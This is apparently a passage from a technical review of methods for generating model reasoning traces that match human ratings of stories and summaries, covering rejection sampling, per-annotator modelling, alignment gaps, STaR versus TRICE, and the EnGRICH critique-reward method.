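Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could infer a trace for each annotator instead of one for the combined rating. In the simplest version, researchers would draw sixteen traces as before and keep one ending in 2, one in 3 and one in 4. This takes no extra calls, but unusual scores are harder to match. If the generator gives the story a 4 only one time in ten, sixteen draws include at least one 4 about 81 percent of the time.

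Such a trace would depend on the score but not on who gave it, so two readers who both gave a 3 would get traces from the same distribution, even if one reads mostly for plot and the other for style. To tell them apart, the generator would need information about each reader, such as earlier ratings or explanations.

Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, used a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to predict each annotator's label on four datasets. They sampled ten predictions per item, each with its reasoning, and compared several ways of choosing among them. The table shows the average error, so lower is better. For sarcasm and paraphrases, which annotators rated on a scale, the error is the distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's, as a share of the scale. For the other two datasets, it is the share of labels predicted incorrectly.

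| Prediction | Sarcasm | Paraphrases | Irony | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's most frequent label | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| A single guess | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Most common label among ten guesses | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Guess with the best-rated reasoning | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Guess closest to the true labels | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

A single guess beat predicting each annotator's most frequent label on only two of the four datasets, and only barely on inference. The last row shows that the ten guesses often included a good one. Some of these good guesses were surely lucky, since irony has only two labels. To find the good guesses without knowing the true labels, Ruiz and colleagues had another model grade every step of the reasoning, but this hardly helped. Rejection sampling can pick out matching traces because it uses the human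 ratings, which aren't available for new items.

Reasoning models may also be poorly suited to predicting how people disagree. Ni and colleagues had models predict what share of annotators would give an item a given label. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with conventional models of the same size. On items where annotators were closely divided, the reasoning models did better in only 18 percent of the comparisons. Conventional models improved when they reasoned briefly before answering, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

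Ni and colleagues then read a sample of 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart gave different predictions. In 85 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while its counterpart took people's different backgrounds into account. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer, encourages this. The traces that Zhang and colleagues drew from DeepSeek-R1 may therefore cover fewer points of view than human raters do, though newer models may do better.

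### Data about individual raters

A reasoning trace for an individual rater requires at least several ratings from each person and a record of who gave each one. He et al. collected 100 judgments per annotator on each of two tasks and set aside 40 of them as possible prompt examples. Their recommended setup gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with the annotator's spoken reasons. On harmlessness, the model correctly predicted 58.1 percent of an annotator's other choices, compared with 48.2 percent without examples. Averaged over all setups, accuracy hardly improved beyond four examples.

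Some of this gain depended on using examples from the same annotator. When the examples came from other annotators, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent choice. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models picked the right one of three options only 36 to 37 percent of the time.

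More data may not make unusual raters easier to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms, none of them large language models, on 46 datasets with individual ratings. The algorithms made larger errors for people who often disagreed with others. The researchers found no significant sign that people with fewer ratings were harder to predict. But this compares different people, so more ratings from the same unusual person might still help.

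Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, trained models to write explanations the way particular annotators would. They used 1,891 explanations, about 14 words each, from four people who had labelled inference items. Their best system predicted an annotator's exact labels 92 percent of the time, but its explanations averaged only 53 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the annotator's own. They don't compare this score with the similarity between two annotators' explanations of the same item, so it's unclear how specific the generated explanations are to each annotator.

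### Fitting a rater's mistakes

Taking the median of several ratings removes some careless errors. Suppose three readers would each give a story a 3 after careful thought, but each has an independent 20 percent chance of giving a different score through inattention. About one in five traces inferred from individual ratings would then lead to a mistaken score. The median would be wrong at most about 10 percent of the time, because at least two of the three readers would have to make a mistake.

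Rejection sampling offers little protection against careless ratings. If a reader enters a 4 by mistake and the generator gives the story a 4 one time in ten, sixteen draws will usually produce a plausible argument for the mistake. A model trained on many such arguments could learn to imitate the reader's carelessness as if it were taste. The risk is greatest for people with few ratings, because a few mistakes can look like a pattern.

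Sarumi and colleagues used explanations from four annotators, who also reviewed their own and each other's explanations. Agreement rose substantially after this review, so part of the original disagreement came from mistakes. A similar review could remove some bad traces, but a plausible defense of a careless rating would probably pass.

A better safeguard is to have people rate some items again after a few weeks. If a reader gives the same story a 2 and later a 4, no model can be expected to predict either score reliably. He and colleagues did not collect repeat ratings, and they acknowledge that this leaves the highest achievable accuracy unknown. To check whether the traces capture anything specific to each person, researchers should also test whether a person's traces predict that person's new ratings better than another person's traces do.

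For new datasets, Zhang and colleagues propose showing raters several candidate traces and asking each rater to choose the one closest to their own reasoning. This would take far less effort than writing an explanation and would link each chosen trace to a particular rater. Raters might pick the most impressive argument instead, especially if none of the candidates matches their real reason, so they should be able to reject all of them.

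## When model and human ratings are far apart

Even when several readers agree on a score, a generator may almost never give it. Rejection sampling can then find no reasoning trace that reaches the score for that story, or it can accept one that reached the score by luck, which is harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method's "efficacy may be reduced in tasks with large alignment gaps", where the ratings a model tends to give are far from the ones people gave. They did not measure how their results change with the size of the gap.

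### Stories that get no trace

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 stories, 200 for each gold rating from 1 to 5, and the generator mostly gives 3s and 4s. The table shows how many stories get at least one matching trace, assuming for simplicity that the acceptance probability depends only on the gold rating.

| Gold rating | Acceptance probability | Coverage, 4 draws | Coverage, 16 draws | Coverage, 64 draws | Share of all traces, 16 draws |
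|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4% | 15% | 47% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 87% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 19% | 56% | 96% | 16% |
| All stories | 0.21 | 48% | 70% | 89% | |

With sixteen draws, 70 percent of the stories get a trace. Stories with a gold rating of 1 make up a fifth of the dataset but only 4 percent of the stories with traces, so a model trained on these traces will probably learn to give 1s as rarely as the generator does. A new codebook would also have too few examples, because its rubric needs fifty traces per level and only about 30 of the stories rated 1 have a trace.

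The stories that remain at each rating level are also unrepresentative. People might give a 1 for engagement to both a garbled story and a fluent but dull one. If the generator gives low scores only to garbled text, the garbled story gets a trace and the dull one doesn't. The trained model then learns to associate a 1 with garbled text, which the generator already did without human ratings, and misses what it could have learned about readers from the dull story.

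Average agreement doesn't reveal this problem. In the example, a single draw matches the gold rating 21 percent of the time. If every story had this acceptance probability, sixteen draws would cover 98 percent of them instead of 70. Plotting coverage against the number of draws can help reveal the problem. If coverage rises quickly at first and then only slowly, the dataset contains a group of items that the generator hardly ever matches. Researchers would need to break coverage down by gold rating to find out which items these are.

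Researchers could also use the sixteen ratings per item to test the effect of the gap directly. They could group the test items by how far the generator's average rating is from the gold rating, then measure the trained model's errors in each group. If training on traces helps only where the generator already agreed with people, the average improvement would not show this.

### Rare matches that are lucky

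When the gap is large, a trace that matches the human rating may be worse than no trace, because it may give the wrong reason. Suppose readers gave 100 fluent stories a 1 because the plots were predictable. Only 1 percent of the generator's traces make this complaint, and half of those end in a 1. Only 1.5 percent of the other traces end in a 1, but there are so many more of them that, if we keep one trace ending in a 1 for each story, about 75 of the 100 will leave out the readers' complaint.

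With sixteen draws, about 27 of the 100 stories get a trace, and only 7 of these traces mention the predictable plot. With 160 draws, 96 stories get a trace, and 24 of the traces mention it. Most of the added traces therefore give wrong reasons, and this is harder to notice than missing traces because the dataset looks complete.

Zhang and colleagues keep the first match, so the only matching trace in sixteen draws counts as much as a trace from a story where all sixteen matched. Researchers can spot suspicious traces by recording how many of the sixteen draws matched. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly proposes using the full pattern of votes when a model compares the same two answers several times, because a majority vote discards the difference between a close split and near-unanimity.

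A single match isn't always luck, because a generator may produce the right reasoning only occasionally. Requiring more matches would also make the missing-story problem worse. If a story needed at least three matches out of sixteen, coverage of the stories rated 2 in the table would fall from 81 to 21 percent, while coverage of those rated 3 would barely fall. It would be better to have a person check the stories with only one or two matches.

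### The questions that STaR lost

In 2023, Phan and colleagues compared their method, TRICE, with STaR and measured how many items each left without a successful rationale. The model was PaLM 2-M, and the items were questions with known answers instead of ratings. STaR ended with a successful rationale for 91.6 percent of the training questions on BIG-Bench Hard, but only 80.2 percent on the math problems of GSM8K. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so STaR had no successful rationale for about 1,480 of them, while TRICE lacked one for only about 90.

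One cause is what STaR tries to maximize. It approximately maximizes the average probability *p* of a right answer, whereas TRICE maximizes the average of log *p*. The two are related by

gradient of *p* = *p* × gradient of log *p*

The extra factor of *p* gives hard questions little influence on training. Other things being equal, a question that the model gets right 2 percent of the time has a thirtieth of the weight of one it gets right 60 percent of the time. Phan and colleagues write that the model may therefore "give up" on questions it can't yet solve. Zhang and colleagues' method weights questions more evenly because it keeps at most one trace per item.

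STaR also tended to get stuck. It always generated the most probable rationale, and between rounds it trained for many steps on one fixed set of rationales. On 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, its final training loss was below 0.01, which means it had practically memorized the rationales. In the next round it would produce the same ones and fail on the same questions. Hints could have broken this cycle, but STaR drops a question when the hinted attempt fails too. TRICE avoids this by making new random attempts throughout training.

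Zhang and colleagues sample only once, before training, so missing items can't build up over rounds this way. Missing items could build up if someone used the trained rater to generate the next set of traces.

### Whether a gap explains the weak results

In the training experiment, a gap between model and human ratings could have caused both the fall in tau on story engagement and the larger squared error on the consistency of news summaries.

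For engagement, Zhang and colleagues suspect a lack of good training examples. HANNA is small, with an average of about 570 stories per criterion after the filter for disagreement, and some of those go into the validation and test sets. But the complexity model still improved with a dataset this small.

A gap between model and human ratings doesn't explain the engagement result well either. With the original codebooks, the four large commercial and open models agreed with people more on engagement (a tau of 0.303) than on summary fluency (0.142), and their squared error was also smaller on engagement. Yet training on DeepSeek-R1 traces improved both tau and squared error on fluency. These four models didn't generate the traces, so the comparison only roughly indicates where the gap is largest. Missing traces also can't explain why tau fell when the small model was trained on ratings alone.

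The traces seem to have been usable. The engagement codebook that Zhang and colleagues made from DeepSeek-R1 traces improved agreement with people. When they trained the Llama-based model on traces from the same generator, its tau hardly changed (0.305 before and 0.292 after), while the Qwen-based model's tau fell sharply. An unlucky training run or a small test set may be part of the explanation. With 100 test stories, for example, tau would have a standard error of about 0.07.

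Several observations would help to tell these explanations apart:

- If a gap is responsible, the trained model should do worst on stories where few of the sixteen draws matched, and about as well as before on the others.
- If there are too few good examples, tau should rise as researchers add engagement ratings of similar quality. A complexity model that trains on equally few stories should also do badly.
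- If the result is mostly noise, repeating the training with a different random seed and a different split of the stories should change it a lot.

A gap between model and human ratings is a more plausible explanation for the summary consistency results. DeepSeek-R1 traces increased the squared error of both small models, and the Qwen-based model's typical error was almost 1.9 points. That model's squared error fell from 2.904 to 2.388 with GPT-4o traces and to 2.666 with ratings alone, so the problem seems to come from DeepSeek-R1's traces rather than the task.

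DeepSeek-R1 may be stricter than the human experts. If it lowers a summary's score for small inaccuracies that the experts don't penalize, many summaries with a gold rating of 5 would get no trace, leaving too few 5s in the training data. The trained model could then still rank the summaries correctly but score them too low, which would explain why tau and ICC3 improved while the squared error grew. With the codebook made from DeepSeek-R1 traces, the squared error fell slightly, which fits this explanation because the codebook method takes the same number of traces for every level.

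If this explanation is right, the trained model's average score will be well below the experts' average, and coverage will be lowest for summaries with a gold rating of 5. Giving each rating level its original weight in training should also reduce the error. If the two averages are close, the cause must be something else, such as model scores that are too spread out.

### More, more varied or better samples

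The simplest remedy is to draw more traces. In the example with 1,000 stories, a story rated 1 would need 299 draws for a 95 percent chance of a match. Researchers can limit the extra computation by stopping at the first match. With a limit of 64 draws per story, they would make an average of 16.2 draws, about the same as drawing sixteen for every story, and coverage would rise from 70 to 89 percent. They would lose the count of matches out of sixteen, but needing many draws to get the first match is also a warning sign.

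Extra draws take more compute when sampling happens during training. When Phan and colleagues drew four rationales per question instead of one, they had to use a quarter as many questions in each training step to keep the total compute the same. The model's accuracy on the training questions then rose much more slowly than with TRICE.

Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for sampling strategies that cover a broader range of possible traces. One option is to split the draws between two generators. Suppose one generator matches people on one draw in ten for half of the stories and one in a thousand for the other half, while the other generator does the reverse. Sixteen draws from either generator would match people at least once on 42 percent of the stories, while eight draws from each would do so on 57 percent. Splitting the draws requires no additional sampling, but it helps only if the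 generators tend to fail on different stories. The finding that models share a standard on subjective questions that differs from people's suggests that the gain would often be smaller.

Researchers could also vary the prompt, for example by asking for the view of an impatient reader or of a fan of surreal fiction. They would have to choose these prompts without looking at the gold rating, because asking for an impatient reader only when the rating was low would give the model a hint. Raising the temperature also adds variety, but at some point it mostly adds random scores, some of which match the gold rating by chance.

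A stronger generator helps when the gap comes from a lack of ability, but it may not match people more often when the gap comes from taste. For example, a weak model may miss a contradiction in the plot that every reader noticed, and it won't produce a sound reason for the low score however many times it is sampled. In the comparison of seven models on HelpSteer3, the strongest model chose the same answer as people only slightly more often than gpt-oss-120b, but its reasons matched people's reasons far more often. A better generator may therefore do more to reduce lucky matches than to increase coverage. It also costs more per trace, and the strongest models often don't show their full reasoning.

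Showing the generator the human rating produces a trace for nearly every item, but the reasoning may merely justify the rating. If researchers show the rating only after all sixteen draws have failed, the traces written with this hint will all be for items where the model and people disagree. The least reliable reasoning in the training set would then be for the items where the model has the most to learn. Marking the hinted traces would at least let researchers train with and without them and compare the results.

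### Hints about reasons

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a hint that contains possible reasons but not the answer, for generative reward models that choose between two responses. Its dataset had 60,000 comparisons with a known human preference, and 12,000 of these, all from HelpSteer3, also had human-written critiques.

They first trained two helper models on the human critiques. One reads a question and two answers and lists one to five key points that a good critique should cover, for example that answer B's multiplication is wrong. The other compares a critique with this list and labels each point as a match, missing or incorrect. "Incorrect" means that the critique contradicts the point, for instance by praising the multiplication. With *m* matches, *u* missing points and *e* incorrect ones, the critique's score is

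*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A critique with two matches, one missing point and one incorrect point scores 4/7, or 0.57. An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one.

The training then works as follows:

1. The reward model makes eight attempts at a comparison, each with a critique and a choice.
2. An attempt with the wrong choice gets a reward of 0, and one with the right choice gets 1 + 0.5*q*. An attempt in the wrong format gets −1.
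3. If all eight attempts are in the right format but make the wrong choice, Li and colleagues pick one at random. They show the model its critique, the key points and their labels, and ask for a new critique and choice. The prompt doesn't include the human preference or mention that the choice was wrong.
4. If the new choice is right, the revised attempt replaces the old one. Otherwise nothing changes.
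5. The model learns from the difference between each reward and the average of the eight.

The third step is necessary because the model learns from differences between rewards, and there are none when all eight are 0. If a revised attempt succeeds with a *q* of 0.57, its reward is 1.29 and the average of the eight rewards is 0.16. Training then makes this attempt more probable and the seven failures less probable. As in STaR, the model learns to produce the revised critique from the original question alone, without the key points.

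Li and colleagues tested two models on seven benchmarks of human preferences and verifiable comparisons. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 62.9 percent and Gemma 3 12B averaged 63.1. Training with a reward only for the right choice raised these averages to 65.9 and 67.4, while the full method raised them to 69.2 and 70.3. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. A critique counts as flawed if the choice was right but the critique failed the F1 test of Wang, Wang and colleagues.

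| Version | Average score, Qwen | Average score, Gemma | Flawed critiques, Qwen | Flawed critiques, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2 | 70.3 | 28.1% | 17.1% |
| No revision after eight failures | 68.3 | 69.3 | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| No reward for covering key points | 66.9 | 68.2 | 34.2% | 25.8% |
| Key-point model fixed after initial training | 66.2 | 66.7 | 33.9% | 23.0% |
| Key points used only where people wrote critiques | 67.2 | 67.4 | 32.7% | 22.1% |

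The revision step, which handles large gaps, contributed the least, about one point for each model. Most of that came from one benchmark, RewardBench 2, where scores fell by more than four points without it. On LitBench, which tests preferences between creative stories and is the closest benchmark to rating stories, removing the step made almost no difference (65.7 with and without it for Qwen, 69.6 and 69.2 for Gemma). Keeping the key-point model up to date mattered much more. With a fixed key-point model, Gemma did worse than when it was rewarded only for right choices.

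A successful revision is also limited evidence of good reasoning, because there are only two answers. When all eight attempts have chosen the wrong one, any revision that switches to the other passes. A model that switches its answer whenever it is criticized would pass every time, even if its reasons were poor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't by itself show that the critique contained better evidence. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that revision works more often than a ninth unguided attempt, which would be the natural control. They don't report how often all eight attempts failed or how many revisions succeeded, so the small effect could mean that the step rarely applied or rarely worked.

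Training with this method takes considerable compute. Besides the eight attempts, each comparison can require 32 checks of a critique against a list of key points. But the finished reward model works without the helpers, so running it takes no more compute than running an ordinary one. The need for human critiques is a larger obstacle. Li and colleagues report gains with fewer of them, but the smallest nonzero number they tried was 3,000.

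The same idea could work better for ratings in one respect, because with five levels the generator would have to find the right score, not just change its answer. If all sixteen draws failed on the genie story, a helper could point out that the trace leaves out how hard the scene changes are to follow, and the generator could rate the story again. But HANNA has no human critiques to train such a helper, and one trained on HelpSteer3 would mostly learn what people look for in chatbot answers.

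### Letting people choose the trace

Zhang and colleagues' other proposal is to have raters choose among candidate traces, which they call "select-and-validate". They did not test it.

The published trace about the genie story has about 220 words, so an average rater would need more than four minutes just to read five candidates of that length. HANNA's workers were expected to finish their whole task in half that time. Short summaries of the candidates would help, and so would limiting the procedure to stories on which the generator rarely matches people. But label-blind sampling produces few or no candidates for those stories, so raters would often be choosing between explanations that the model wrote after seeing the rating. The procedure also suits new datasets better than old ones, because the original raters of an old dataset are usually no longer working on it and would hardly remember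 why they gave a story a 2.

Even a small study of this kind could test the method's main assumption, that traces which reach the human rating resemble the rater's reasoning more than other traces do. Researchers could give each rater four label-blind traces with the final verdicts removed, two that had ended in the rater's score and two that had ended one level away, and ask which was closest to their own reasoning. If the scores were further apart, a rater who disliked a story could reject the favorable traces by their tone. If raters chose a trace that had reached their score only about half the time, a matching score would be little evidence of their reasons.
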